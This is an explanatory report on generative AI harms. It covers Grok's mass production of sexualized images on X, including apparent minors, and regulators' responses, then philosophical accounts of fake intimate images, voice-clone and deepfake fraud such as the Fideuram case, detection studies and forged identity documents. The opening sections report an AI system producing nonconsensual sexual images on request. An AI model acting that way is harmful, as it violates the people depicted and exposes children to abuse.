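The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from all those Grok had posted. An AI tool marked 12,995 of them as sexualized, which suggests a total of about 3 million, or 190 a minute. To count sexualized images of children, people also reviewed the pictures and included only those whose subject was clearly under 18. They found 101, which suggests a total of about 23,000.

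Because the count was only 101, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the sample was random and every judgment was right. The estimate also covers all sexualized pictures that appear to show children, a broader category than illegal images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, goes further than the count supports by writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. In January, Australia's online safety regulator said that the possible child exploitation cases it had reviewed so far did not meet the legal threshold, according to *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026).

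AI Forensics found that 2 percent of the images in its sample showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure covers images of any kind, includes 18-year-olds and relies on a Google model's age estimates, so it doesn't contradict the 0.5 percent in the other sample.

The three overall shares are also closer than they look. In the AI Forensics sample, 81 percent of the people in minimal attire presented as women, so roughly 43 percent of all the images showed women dressed this way, very close to the 41 percent in the Times analysis. The 65 percent figure covers both sexes and all ages, and includes any photorealistic picture of a person in swimwear. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to make nudes, so probably few of the images on X were nudes.

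None of the counts shows how many of the people pictured had consented. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not look at the requests or the original photographs, so its count of 3 million may include pictures of invented people and pictures that users requested of themselves. The Guardian reported on a doctoral researcher's sample of about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. That share may not hold for all 3 million. But even if one picture in ten showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 pictures in 11 days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

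On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation on the platform to paying users. On January 14, it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by January 13 and 14. Because most of that two-day period came before the second announcement, X had presumably tightened some restriction before announcing it.

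These restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics found that the images there could be far more explicit than those on X. As of January 15, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the 20,000-image sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

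Later checks suggest that the problem shrank but did not go away. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit fakes on the Grok platform. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material (Hutchinson, *X continues to host CSAM content*, 2026). Neither check produced a rate that can be compared with January's.

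### Where the investigations stand

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within days. Slower investigations followed elsewhere, and the two most prominent have not reached a decision. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X on January 12. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes. The case therefore seems not to cover Grok's separate app and website.

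In October, Ofcom also set aside the part of the case about children's access to pornography, after X fixed a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that the part about illegal content remained open, with no findings yet. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

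The European Commission opened its own case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle notes that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed mentions Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission's case was still undecided in early December, and Vergnolle doubts that adding rules, such as the EU's new ban on "nudification" tools, is better than enforcing the old ones.

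Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry in February under data protection law. That law may suit substitution better than it first appears, because it covers what a company does with personal data as well as how it obtained them, and a public photograph of someone's face is still personal data. French authorities have also raided X's Paris offices in a criminal case, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026).

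Victims and American states have gone to court as well. In July, Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). In November, the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued over the images, alleging that Musk's companies deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users (Huo, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon sue Elon Musk's SpaceXSI over deepfake nonconsensual sexual images*, NPR). The company replied that it had acted promptly and that the people responsible had broken its terms of service and worked to get around its protections. xAI had itself sued one such user in July.

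### Effects on the people pictured

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), and 2.2 percent said they had been victims. The American child-safety nonprofit Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 6 percent said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 13 percent said they knew someone it had happened to. Both surveys predate the Grok episode and include only cases that respondents knew about.

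The best evidence on how victims fare comes from interviews. For *It's Torture for the Soul* (2021), Clare McGlynn and colleagues spoke to 75 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand who had suffered image-based sexual abuse, a category that includes altered pictures. Many described their lives as split into before and after the abuse, and the harm as never ending because the images might resurface at any time. Some withdrew from the internet and from other people. Much of this evidence concerns real photographs, though, and people who volunteer for such interviews may be among the worst affected.

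A fake intimate image can have effects similar to those of a real one. In 2018, somebody circulated a pornographic video with the face of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. She wrote that she went to the hospital with heart palpitations and anxiety, and began to censor herself online. When a journalist writes less, this also harms her readers.

Asher Flynn and colleagues (2025) interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims of sexualized deepfakes in Australia, and the perpetrators tended to play down the harm. Teenagers seem to take it more seriously. In a 2024 survey by Internet Matters, a British online-safety organization, 55 percent said it would be worse for someone to share a deepfake nude of them than a real one. Most of them were imagining the experience, so their answers are weak evidence of how it feels. They are still a strong reason not to assume that young people will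 shrug off a picture because it is fake.

### What is wrong with a false picture

The usual explanations of what was wrong with the thefts of 2014 do not apply to fake images, because nobody entered a private account or found out what the victim's body looks like. Mainz's doubt about whether a false guess can violate privacy also applies to a false picture. If everyone knows the picture is fake, it isn't a lie either. The victims' distress matters a great deal, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because victims who never learn of the picture feel none.

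Carl Öhman's *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020) makes the puzzle more precise by comparing private deepfakes with sexual fantasies. Most people think it is wrong to make a pornographic fake of someone without their consent, even for private use, but permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about them. Yet both use the person's appearance without asking, both are false, and neither is shared with anyone else, so it is hard to condemn only the deepfake without identifying a difference between them.

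Öhman distinguishes pornographic deepfakes from fantasies by their social role rather than by the individual act. Pornographic deepfakes overwhelmingly depict women, and as a practice they help reduce women to sexual objects. In the Grok figures, about four in five of the people in minimal attire presented as women, which supports the claim about who is depicted. The practice also affects women who were not pictured if they stop posting photographs or take less part in public debate.

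However, this account misses a woman's main objection to finding a fake of herself, which is that the picture is of her, not that it contributes to inequality. It also doesn't easily explain what is wrong with a single picture, which adds almost nothing to a worldwide practice, or with fakes of men. Öhman can reply that many wrongs each add little to a larger harm, as when one person dodges a small tax. But unlike tax evasion, a fake intimate image has a particular victim.

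In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), Adrienne de Ruiter argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not always wrong. Whether one is wrong depends on whether the person portrayed would object, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intends. For de Ruiter, the distinctive wrong is using someone's image or voice to portray them in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. Because face and voice are so closely tied to identity, de Ruiter thinks people should have a right to protection against such manipulation. One woman made a similar complaint on X on January 5, telling Grok, "I didn’t give you my permission".

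A rule against every deepfake whose subject would be unwilling to appear in it would forbid too much. A president would be unwilling to appear in a satirical deepfake about a broken promise, but making one may be acceptable. De Ruiter can defend the satire by pointing to the maker's intent and the lack of deception. But the maker of a clearly labeled sexual fake could use the same defense, claiming that they deceived nobody and meant no harm.

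Claire Benn's *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (2025) closes much of this gap by distinguishing consent to sex from consent to being filmed having it. A man who secretly films sex with his partner wrongs her even though she consented to everything in the film. Benn concludes that using a person, their likeness or their photograph to produce pornography requires its own consent, even when no sexual act took place. The satirist doesn't need this consent, because a video about a broken promise isn't a sexual image.

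Unlike Öhman's account, Benn's argument also separates the complaint of the person depicted from harm to women in general. It requires a view about why sexual images are special, and someone who finds that view unconvincing will not be persuaded by the example of the secret film. But hardly anyone finds it unconvincing in ordinary life. People who happily appear in a stranger's holiday snapshot would object to the same stranger making a nude image of them.

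Regina Rini and Leah Cohen describe several further harms in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022). One is a form of objectification in which software combines parts of different women's bodies into a pliable figure who cannot consent to anything. Another is "illocutionary wronging", or forcing someone to say things they would rather not have to say. If students pass around a fake of their teacher, she must either say nothing or make her body a topic of discussion at work by telling the principal, and perhaps the parents, that the body in the picture isn't hers.

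The harm to memory is more speculative. Rini and Cohen imagine "panoptic gaslighting", in which many altered recordings of one person's life make her doubt her own recollections. Psychologists have shown that something like this can happen on a small scale. In *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Lies* (2002), Kimberley Wade and colleagues showed 20 adults a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon, and half came to remember at least part of a ride that never happened. Persuading an adult that she recently posed for a nude is much harder. The risk is perhaps greatest for someone who once sent intimate pictures to a partner and can't be sure whether the fake is one of them.

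### Labeled, private and undiscovered fakes

A clear label saying that the picture is fake mostly removes the need to deny that it is real. Something close to this happened on X, where Grok's own account posted the images in answer to visible requests, so anyone who saw the exchange knew that a chatbot had made them. The woman who told Grok to delete the image still had to speak publicly about something she had not chosen to discuss. A labeled picture is still wrong on De Ruiter's and Benn's accounts because a label does not supply consent, and on Öhman's because a labeled fake can degrade women as effectively as an unlabeled one.

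Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace's *Deepfake Privacy* (2021) surveyed a representative sample of American adults. Labeling a deepfake as fictional made it seem substantially less wrong to respondents, but the label did not make pornographic deepfakes seem less wrong. A survey cannot settle a moral question, but this one suggests that deception is not people's main objection to sexual fakes.

Philosophers disagree more about fakes that are never shared. On Benn's account, making the image is wrong even if no one else sees it. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins disagree in *Deepfake Pornography and the Ethics of Non-Veridical Representations* (2023). They argue that distributing deepfakes is wrong because people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity, roughly who they are in other people's eyes. A picture that stays on one person's computer does not do this, so they find it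 worrying but perhaps not wrong in itself.

Most people who might be pictured agree at least partly with Benn. Natalie Brigham and colleagues asked 315 Americans about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves for *Violation of My Body* (2024). The participants strongly opposed making sexual fakes without consent, and opposed sharing them even more. An account that locates the wrong entirely in making the image can't by itself explain why sharing is worse. The harms that Rini and Cohen describe can help explain this, because they mostly begin when somebody else sees the picture.

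A private fake also differs from a fantasy because it is a file that can leak. If the maker used an online service, the company may have a copy too. The woman in the picture had no intimate photograph to protect, but now there is a fake that could harm her in the same way as a real one, and she has to rely on someone she never trusted with it to keep it secure.

The person who never finds out is a different case, because many others may have seen the picture. Colleagues may smile at her or pass her over for a job, and she will not know why. Nobody has forced her to deny anything, because she does not know the picture exists. Her standing has still suffered, so Story and Jenkins can say that she has been wronged, as can anyone who bases the wrong on lack of consent. Similarly, someone spied on through a bathroom window is wronged even if they never discover it, although the voyeur sees something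 real.

Many women on X probably found out about the fake images, because users often requested them in replies to the women's own photographs. People whose pictures were put through an app in private had no such warning. The removal procedure in the US TAKE IT DOWN Act does not help them, because it begins with a request from the person depicted, and they cannot ask for the removal of an image they don't know exists.

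## Voices, faces and documents as proof of identity

Unlike a fake intimate image, a fake proof of identity causes harm only if a verifier accepts it, so the harm depends on what the verifier checks.

### Three kinds of proof

Security specialists divide proofs of identity into three authentication factors: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a bank card or a phone; and something you are, such as a fingerprint, a face or a voice. Many services ask for two different factors because someone who steals a password usually doesn't have the owner's phone.

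A password works only as long as it stays secret, but people reveal their faces and voices to strangers every day. Faces and voices could still serve as proof of identity because knowing what someone looked or sounded like did not enable anyone else to look or sound that way. Handwritten signatures likewise appear openly on checks and letters, and they have value only because most people can't copy them well.

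Skilled imitators could defeat these proofs of identity before generative AI. Between 2015 and 2017, swindlers took more than €50 million by posing as France's defense minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, in calls to wealthy people, sometimes on video with a silicone mask. The scheme required actors and a mask maker. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of voters received a call in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The man who made the recording received $150, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025).

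Hotels, landlords and employers may all have seen what is printed on an identity card, so its value as proof depends on having the card itself and on how hard it is to make another one. Governments therefore add holograms, raised lettering and special plastics. Most of that protection is lost when a new customer sends a website a photograph of the card. Nobody can feel raised lettering in a photograph, and a still picture doesn't show how a hologram changes when the card is tilted. It is also hard to tell from the photograph whether the customer has the card or only a picture of one. A forger then needs only a convincing picture of a card, which is much easier to make than the card itself, especially with an image generator.

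### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026, fraudsters tricked Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, into sending €95 million to foreign accounts, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) describes the events in more detail, based on reporting by Corriere della Sera, the newspaper that broke the story. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment, so some details may be wrong.

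The fraud began with a WhatsApp message to Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. The sender asked for urgent help with an international deal and hinted at technical problems that kept Intesa from acting itself. Molesini could judge whether the request was plausible, and it was. Fideuram belongs to Intesa and manages about €450 billion, so a transfer of nearly €100 million was large but not strange. The check on the sender's identity failed, because a plausible request is not evidence of who sent it.

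Molesini then got a phone call from someone who claimed to be the head of an international law firm's Italian office, acting as intermediary. He knew that lawyer personally, and the voice sounded right to him, but Reuters' sources say the callers had copied it with AI. Recognizing a familiar voice failed as a check on identity. The same group was also behind the earlier message, so the call added no evidence, though it seemed to confirm the message independently.

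Emails impersonating the law firm then supplied the names of companies and the accounts to pay. Nothing in either report suggests that anyone confirmed the account details with the real firm before the money left.

Molesini then told his finance director to start the transfers. An identity check at this stage would have correctly confirmed that the order came from the real chairman. Neither report mentions a stolen password or an intruder in Fideuram's systems. The fraudsters deceived a person with the authority to move the money instead of stealing his credentials, and he would have passed a stronger log-in too. The finance department lacked a check on whether the deal existed.

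Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly, but only after the money had gone, and alerted banks and authorities abroad. A bank in China returned €40 million at once, and investigators recovered more from a bank in Portugal. Reuters puts the recovered sum at roughly €53 million and the missing sum at some €36 million. That leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unaccounted for. The gap is too large to be a rounding error, and neither report explains it. Molesini, who resigned in March citing personal reasons, is not under investigation. Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe.

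Nobody has published the facts needed to tell whether this was substitution in the strict sense. Il Post notes that recordings of prominent people are easy to find in interviews, conference talks and company videos. The fraudsters may have used public recordings like these, or they may have had a private one. It is also unclear how they knew that the chairman would trust this particular lawyer. Fraudsters were impersonating executives by email long before they could clone voices, so the message and the emails might have been enough by themselves.

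Another case suggests that they might not have been. In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. The employee stopped suspecting it after a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and other colleagues, and Arup lost about $25 million. In both cases, the synthesized likeness seemed to confirm a written request that the recipient might otherwise have questioned.

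### What listeners can tell

The experiments on cloned voices suggest that Molesini's mistake was ordinary. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of short clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners heard one person about 80 percent of the time. They were not simply saying yes to every pair, since the typical listener mistook two different people with similar voices for one person in only 11 percent of such pairs.

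*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a lower figure from a much larger experiment, in which 1,290 listeners judged the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners matched a clone to the real speaker 59 percent of the time, almost as often as they matched two real recordings of the same speaker (69 percent). They also mistook two different speakers for one person 26 percent of the time.

Differences in how the recordings were made probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Barrington and colleagues' speakers answered a set of prompts through the same web application, whereas Tang and Groh took their real clips from separate interviews and podcasts, where the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood all vary. Ordinary phone calls vary in the same way, so someone who hung up whenever a caller sounded slightly different from usual would hang up on many real friends.

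Most of these listeners did not know the speakers. In Tang and Groh's study, they correctly named the first speaker in only about 22 percent of trials. Molesini knew the lawyer, but there is little evidence that acquaintances notice what strangers miss. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard a clone of a university professor they knew and correctly recognized the clone only 37 percent of the time.

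In other experiments, people judge whether a voice is human at all. Barrington and colleagues tested a separate group of 300 people this way, and Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested groups of 50. Researchers have run similar tests with pictures and videos. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, had 110 people judge photographs of real people alongside faces that a chatbot had invented. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed an estimated 118 student volunteers silent five-second clips of people speaking in public. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports how 195 people judged real and deepfake videos.

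| Study | Participants | Material | Fakes judged real | Real items judged real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | cloned voices | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | cloned voices | 58% | 62% |
| Kramer and colleagues | 110 | invented faces | 80% | 62% |
| Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | silent videos | 47% | 76% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | videos | 28% | 79% |

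Listeners who could not tell the difference at all would have the same figure in both columns. Lavan and colleagues' listeners came close to that, and a second experiment with 50 new listeners gave 70 and 72 percent. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have made the real voices sound less human. Barrington and colleagues' listeners did better but still mistook about two in five clones for real people.

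*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a real scam, but its evidence is the weakest. Participants heard 16 clips of fraudulent calls about bank problems, taxes and prizes, and judged whether each voice was AI or human. They were right 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. But only 22 people took part, the clips used two AI voices and two human ones, and the AI voices were stock voices rather than clones of particular people.

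In nearly all these experiments, the participants knew that some of the material was fake. Molesini had no such warning and was under pressure to act quickly. But the target of a real call can ask questions, which someone listening to a recording cannot do, and a caller with a perfect copy of a lawyer's voice may not know the answers, such as where the two men last had lunch.

### What viewers can tell

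Kramer and colleagues' result is the most striking in the table, because viewers found the invented faces more convincing than the photographs. In another experiment they used pictures of famous people, and their conclusion is the title of their paper. Viewers already know what a famous person looks like, so a fake has to be more accurate to convince them. Celebrities are also a special case because image generators have probably learned from thousands of pictures of them.

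*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that newer image generators do not always fool more people. Each of the 524 participants saw a mixture of real faces and faces generated by one of five systems. Before any training, participants judged single images correctly about 57 percent of the time when the fakes came from a system released in 2020, but nearly 90 percent of the time when they came from one released in 2024. Two groups shown a chatbot's images from 2025 scored 75 and 82 percent. Viewers noticed that the newer systems tended to make people look too polished.

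Kramer and colleagues also used a chatbot, yet their participants recognized only 20 percent of its faces as fake. This is probably because the researchers matched each generated face to a real photograph, including its general image quality, whereas Guo and colleagues used whatever the system produced. People may spot typical output from a recent system fairly easily but miss carefully prepared output. A fraudster needs only one good picture, so Kramer and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to carefully prepared fraud. Guo and colleagues' result better reflects what careless or hurried users produce.

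How well people spot fake video also depends on the generator. In a study by Shykula and colleagues, participants caught 76.5 percent of the fake clips from the easiest system to detect and 25.2 percent from the hardest. They also called 24 percent of the real clips fake, almost the same rate as for the hardest system, so the paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, is accurate for that system. Across all systems, participants caught 52.6 percent of the fakes, so they could tell fake from real to some extent. Shykula and colleagues describe that result as near chance, but it would be near chance only if participants had also called about half of the real clips fake.

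Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* did considerably better, which is a reason not to treat any one figure as the human success rate. They made more mistakes on the deepfakes than on the real videos but were just as confident about both, so how sure someone feels is not much use as a warning.

*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested 63 "super-recognizers", people who are unusually good at recognizing faces. They caught only 41 percent of the synthetic faces, compared with 30 to 31 percent for 123 ordinary viewers. About five minutes of training helped both groups by a similar amount, and super-recognizers who had it scored above chance.

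Guo and colleagues also found that training helped. After a short video and some practice on the faults of one system, people judged between 68 and 97 percent of single images correctly, depending on the system. The 342 who came back five months later had kept their gains. But general advice about AI faces lowered accuracy on images from the 2024 system from 88 to 81 percent. General training is the more realistic kind, because a bank clerk looking at a customer's picture can't know which system might have made it. For voices, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in which hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand helped only slightly.

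### Automated checks

Some banks use software that compares a caller's voice with a stored recording. Tang and Groh warn that such software would probably accept cloned voices, because developers train it to identify the speaker, and a good clone has the speaker's vocal characteristics. In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a synthetic copy of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds, a British bank. He also had to give his date of birth, which, like his voice, is not very secret. This single case doesn't show how often such checks fail.

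Tang and Groh suggest adding software that judges voices as human listeners do, to flag clones that people would hear as a different speaker. This would catch only the less convincing clones, since listeners accepted 59 percent of all the clones they heard. It would also flag many honest customers, because the same listeners thought that two real recordings of one person came from different people 31 percent of the time. A bank could use such a flag as a reason to ask another question, but not to refuse service.

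Programs that look for signs of AI in video have had trouble detecting the output of new generators. Shykula and colleagues tested nine such programs. They measured how often a program would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video, so 50 percent is no better than chance. The programs scored between 76 and 94 percent on an older collection of deepfakes, but only between 44 and 70 percent on clips from new generators.

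Much of the problem seems to be outdated training, since all nine programs were trained on a collection of manipulated faces published in 2019. When the researchers retrained the best program on clips from one recent system, its average score across all the systems rose from 76 to 82 percent on the part of the collection they used for this test. Retraining it on clips from a second system made almost no difference, and retraining it on clips from a third lowered the score to 72 percent. A company that buys a detector therefore has to keep checking what its makers trained it on.

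The software and the viewers did not always miss the same fakes. The system whose fakes fooled people most often was among the easier ones for several of the detection programs, which scored 80 to 84 percent on it. Using software and human viewers together might catch more fakes than using either alone. The tests covered only research programs and videos of public speaking, so the scores do not measure how well commercial identity checks perform.

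The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examines 17 face-swapping tools and how far they threaten the remote identity checks that banks make on new customers. Five of the tools could apparently work in real time, which fooling a live video check would require. Only six reproduced subtle expressions well, and none could clone a voice.

These findings rest entirely on the websites and documentation of the 17 tools, none of which the researchers tested directly. People who offer such tools have reason to exaggerate. Yet the researchers say in their summary that some tools already deliver impersonation "capable of undermining" remote identity checks, which a review of advertising cannot establish. They are more cautious elsewhere, judging that most of a further eight tools, of a different type, seem limited in their ability to defeat modern checks reliably. They gathered their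 list of tools between July 2024 and April 2025, so by late 2026 both the tools and the checks had had well over a year to improve.

The report adds company figures to its own findings. One company recorded a 783 percent increase in one kind of attack in 2024, and another recorded an 88 percent rise in 2025. Both companies sell identity checks, and neither percentage means much without the number of attacks it started from.

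Police reports are better evidence that real checks have failed. In early 2024, the Hong Kong police described a group that had used eight lost identity cards to apply for 90 loans and open 54 bank accounts in the previous year. The group had fooled facial recognition at least 20 times with deepfakes of the people on the cards. The police did not say how many attempts had failed, so the success rate is unknown.

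### Forged documents

Unlike the Hong Kong group, which had real cards, a Ukrainian man sold pictures of cards that had never existed. In 2026, he pleaded guilty in a federal court in New York to running the website that sold them, and he agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Prosecutors said the site used AI and had sold more than 10,000 images of fake passports, driver's licenses and other documents from the United States and dozens of other countries. The site sold only images because its customers needed nothing more for a remote check.

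The case shows that there was a market for the fakes, but not how many of those sold were used successfully for fraud. The 10,000 would include any that banks rejected as well as those that opened accounts.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, said in a November 2024 alert that criminals had opened accounts with identities probably produced with generative AI, and had used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. The alert also described a rise since 2023 in reports of suspected deepfakes, particularly fake identity documents. It gave no totals, and a bank's suspicion that AI made a document can be wrong, since an ordinary image editor can also make a fake license.

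Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, reported that AI tools had produced 2 percent of the fake documents it detected in 2025. The low figure is somewhat more believable because Sumsub has an interest in making the threat look large. But the figure covers only the fakes that Sumsub caught and could attribute to AI. It excludes forgeries good enough to pass, so the percentage could be low either because AI forgeries are rare or because they escape detection.

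### Invented people and impersonated people

A forged document can carry the details of a real person or of someone who doesn't exist. The website in the New York case let customers supply the details or have the site make them up. Whether the person is real greatly affects the chance that someone will discover the fraud.

An impersonated person may notice the fraud when she receives a bill for a loan she never took out, or a letter from a bank thanking her for opening an account. The owners of the eight Hong Kong cards had reported them lost, which gave the police a lead. The lawyer whose voice the Fideuram fraudsters copied could have exposed them quickly if anyone had called him.

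If a fraudster borrows money under an invented name, birth date and face, no real person receives an unexpected bill and disputes it. The lender notices a problem only when the payments stop, and may write the loan off as an ordinary bad debt. The fraud still has victims, including the lender and anyone whose stolen money passes through the account, but none of them can report being impersonated.

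Inventing a person is also a more complete substitute for stealing private information than impersonating someone, because it requires nothing from any real person, whereas an impersonator needs at least a picture or recording of the target. A criminal who wanted an account in another name once had to steal or buy a real person's details. Data protection could in principle prevent that, but it can't prevent a criminal from making up the details.

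A common remote check compares the customer's face with the photograph on an identity card. This helps catch a thief using someone else's card. If the customer is an invented person, a match shows only that the two pictures agree, and the same fraudster may have made both. The check becomes informative again if the verifier can confirm with the supposed issuing authority that it issued the card.

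Voices may differ from faces in this respect. Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' second experiment, who heard all the kinds of voice together, judged clones of real people to be human 70 percent of the time, but invented voices only 39 percent of the time. The invented faces in Kramer and colleagues' test did not show this weakness. But the voices date from October 2024, and newer invented ones may sound better.

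Many false identities combine real and invented information. American lenders have long dealt with fraudsters who attach an invented name to a real Social Security number, often a child's. The child probably won't notice until they apply for credit as an adult. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a remote programmer who turned out to be a North Korean using a real American's stolen identity and a stock photograph altered by AI. The background check found no problems because the American really existed. AI supplied only the face, and the fraud still depended on stolen information.

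Counts based on complaints, such as the FBI's published totals, tend to miss invented people because there is no real person to complain. Companies' counts of detected fakes miss any that passed. A better source is the documents customers submit to open bank accounts. According to the Treasury's alert, banks often discovered false identities when they reviewed these documents again. A bank that did this for a random sample of its accounts could estimate how many of its customers do not exist, though the estimate would leave out forgeries that pass the second review.

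## Which defenses lose their point and which keep it

A bank can guard its customers' records perfectly and still open an account for someone a fraudster made up. The general argument behind such cases is short:

1. Access control prevents a harm only if someone needs the controlled information to cause it.
2. For some harms, people with a generative model no longer need that information.
3. So access control no longer prevents those people from causing those harms.

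The conclusion follows, but only for particular harms. A password on a photo archive still keeps strangers from seeing the real pictures, even though it can't stop anyone from making fake ones.

The second premise is also false for many harms. Ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays, works only on the real files. A criminal who generated a perfect imitation of a hospital's records would have nothing to hold for ransom. A model also cannot replace the money in a bank account, or reproduce a message with high min-entropy, because public material leaves too many possibilities to guess from.

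Generative AI most clearly makes stealing private information unnecessary when a convincing fake is enough to do the harm, as with fake nudes. Blackmailers once needed a real secret, but now a fake may be enough if the victim expects other people to believe it. A victim who is sure that nobody will believe it has much less reason to pay.

### What each defense assumes

| Defense | What it assumes | Whether that still holds |
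|---|---|---|
| Encryption | The attacker needs the encrypted content | Yes, unless public material reveals the same fact or a fake would do |
| Passwords | The attacker has to get into the account and can't guess the password | Yes for harms that need the account, if the password is random |
| Removing names from data | The remaining details do not point to one person | Often not, and less so as models improve |
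| Collecting less data | Nobody can misuse facts that nobody recorded | Partly, because people can infer some of those facts |
| Consent | People know what they reveal when they agree to share something | Often not |
| Breach notification | Harm begins with an event that an organization can detect | Not for inferences or fakes made from public material |
| Security questions | Only the account's owner knows the answer | No, unless the answer is random |
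| Voice and face checks | Only the real person can look or sound like that | Not when the check is remote and relies on appearance alone |
| Document images | A convincing picture is hard to make without the document | No |

Encryption and passwords lose the least value, because they mostly protect things a model cannot replace. The weaknesses that models found in cryptography in 2026 are a separate problem, since they could let an attacker break encryption rather than bypass it.

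A password also stops outsiders from acting as the account's owner, such as by sending emails or moving money. But if a website resets the password for anyone who knows the name of the owner's first pet, that name works as a second password. An attacker who finds it in an old post and uses it to read the owner's mail has still committed a breach, because the name replaced only the password and the attacker still had to get into the account to do the harm.

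Security questions, voice and face checks, and document images all accept as proof of identity something that other people can see, hear or look up. A guard who sees an employee walk through the door every morning is about as hard to fool as ever, but is easier to fool when the employee's face appears on a screen. A remote check can still be useful as one of several, because cloning a customer's voice doesn't give an attacker the customer's phone.

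### Four incidents without a break-in

Removing names, collecting less data and asking for consent are meant to make information safe to hold or publish, but all three had failed in well-known cases before generative AI. Landis and Kroll, in *Mitigating Inference Risks with the NIST Privacy Framework* (2024), examined four incidents in which people inferred something sensitive from seemingly harmless information.

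In 2014, Harvard and MIT published data about students on their online learning platform, edX. They had removed the names and altered other details so that no student would stand out. A researcher still identified some students, and showed that an employer or a classmate could do the same without special training. New York's taxi commission released a year of trip records that did not name passengers, but the exact times and places were enough to identify some of them, including a man who had visited several strip clubs.

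The other two incidents exposed organizations. In 2018, the fitness app Strava published a map that combined its users' exercise routes around the world. Bright tracks in the Afghan wilderness showed where soldiers were jogging around their bases, and the map helped reveal a secret CIA site in Djibouti. In 1998, the owner of 59 Domino's outlets in the Washington area told a newspaper that pizza orders rose with government activity. An enemy could therefore take an unusually busy night of orders from the Pentagon as a warning of an attack.

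The edX and taxi cases show why removing names is a weak defense. Lermen and colleagues cite an estimate, made long before language models, that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87 percent of Americans.

Collecting less data would have helped the edX students. The platform had asked for their sex, birth year and level of education, which it didn't need to run a course and which made them easier to identify. But Strava's map showed the soldiers' routes even though it contained no personal details. Collecting less only removes data that a service doesn't need, and a running app has to record where people run.

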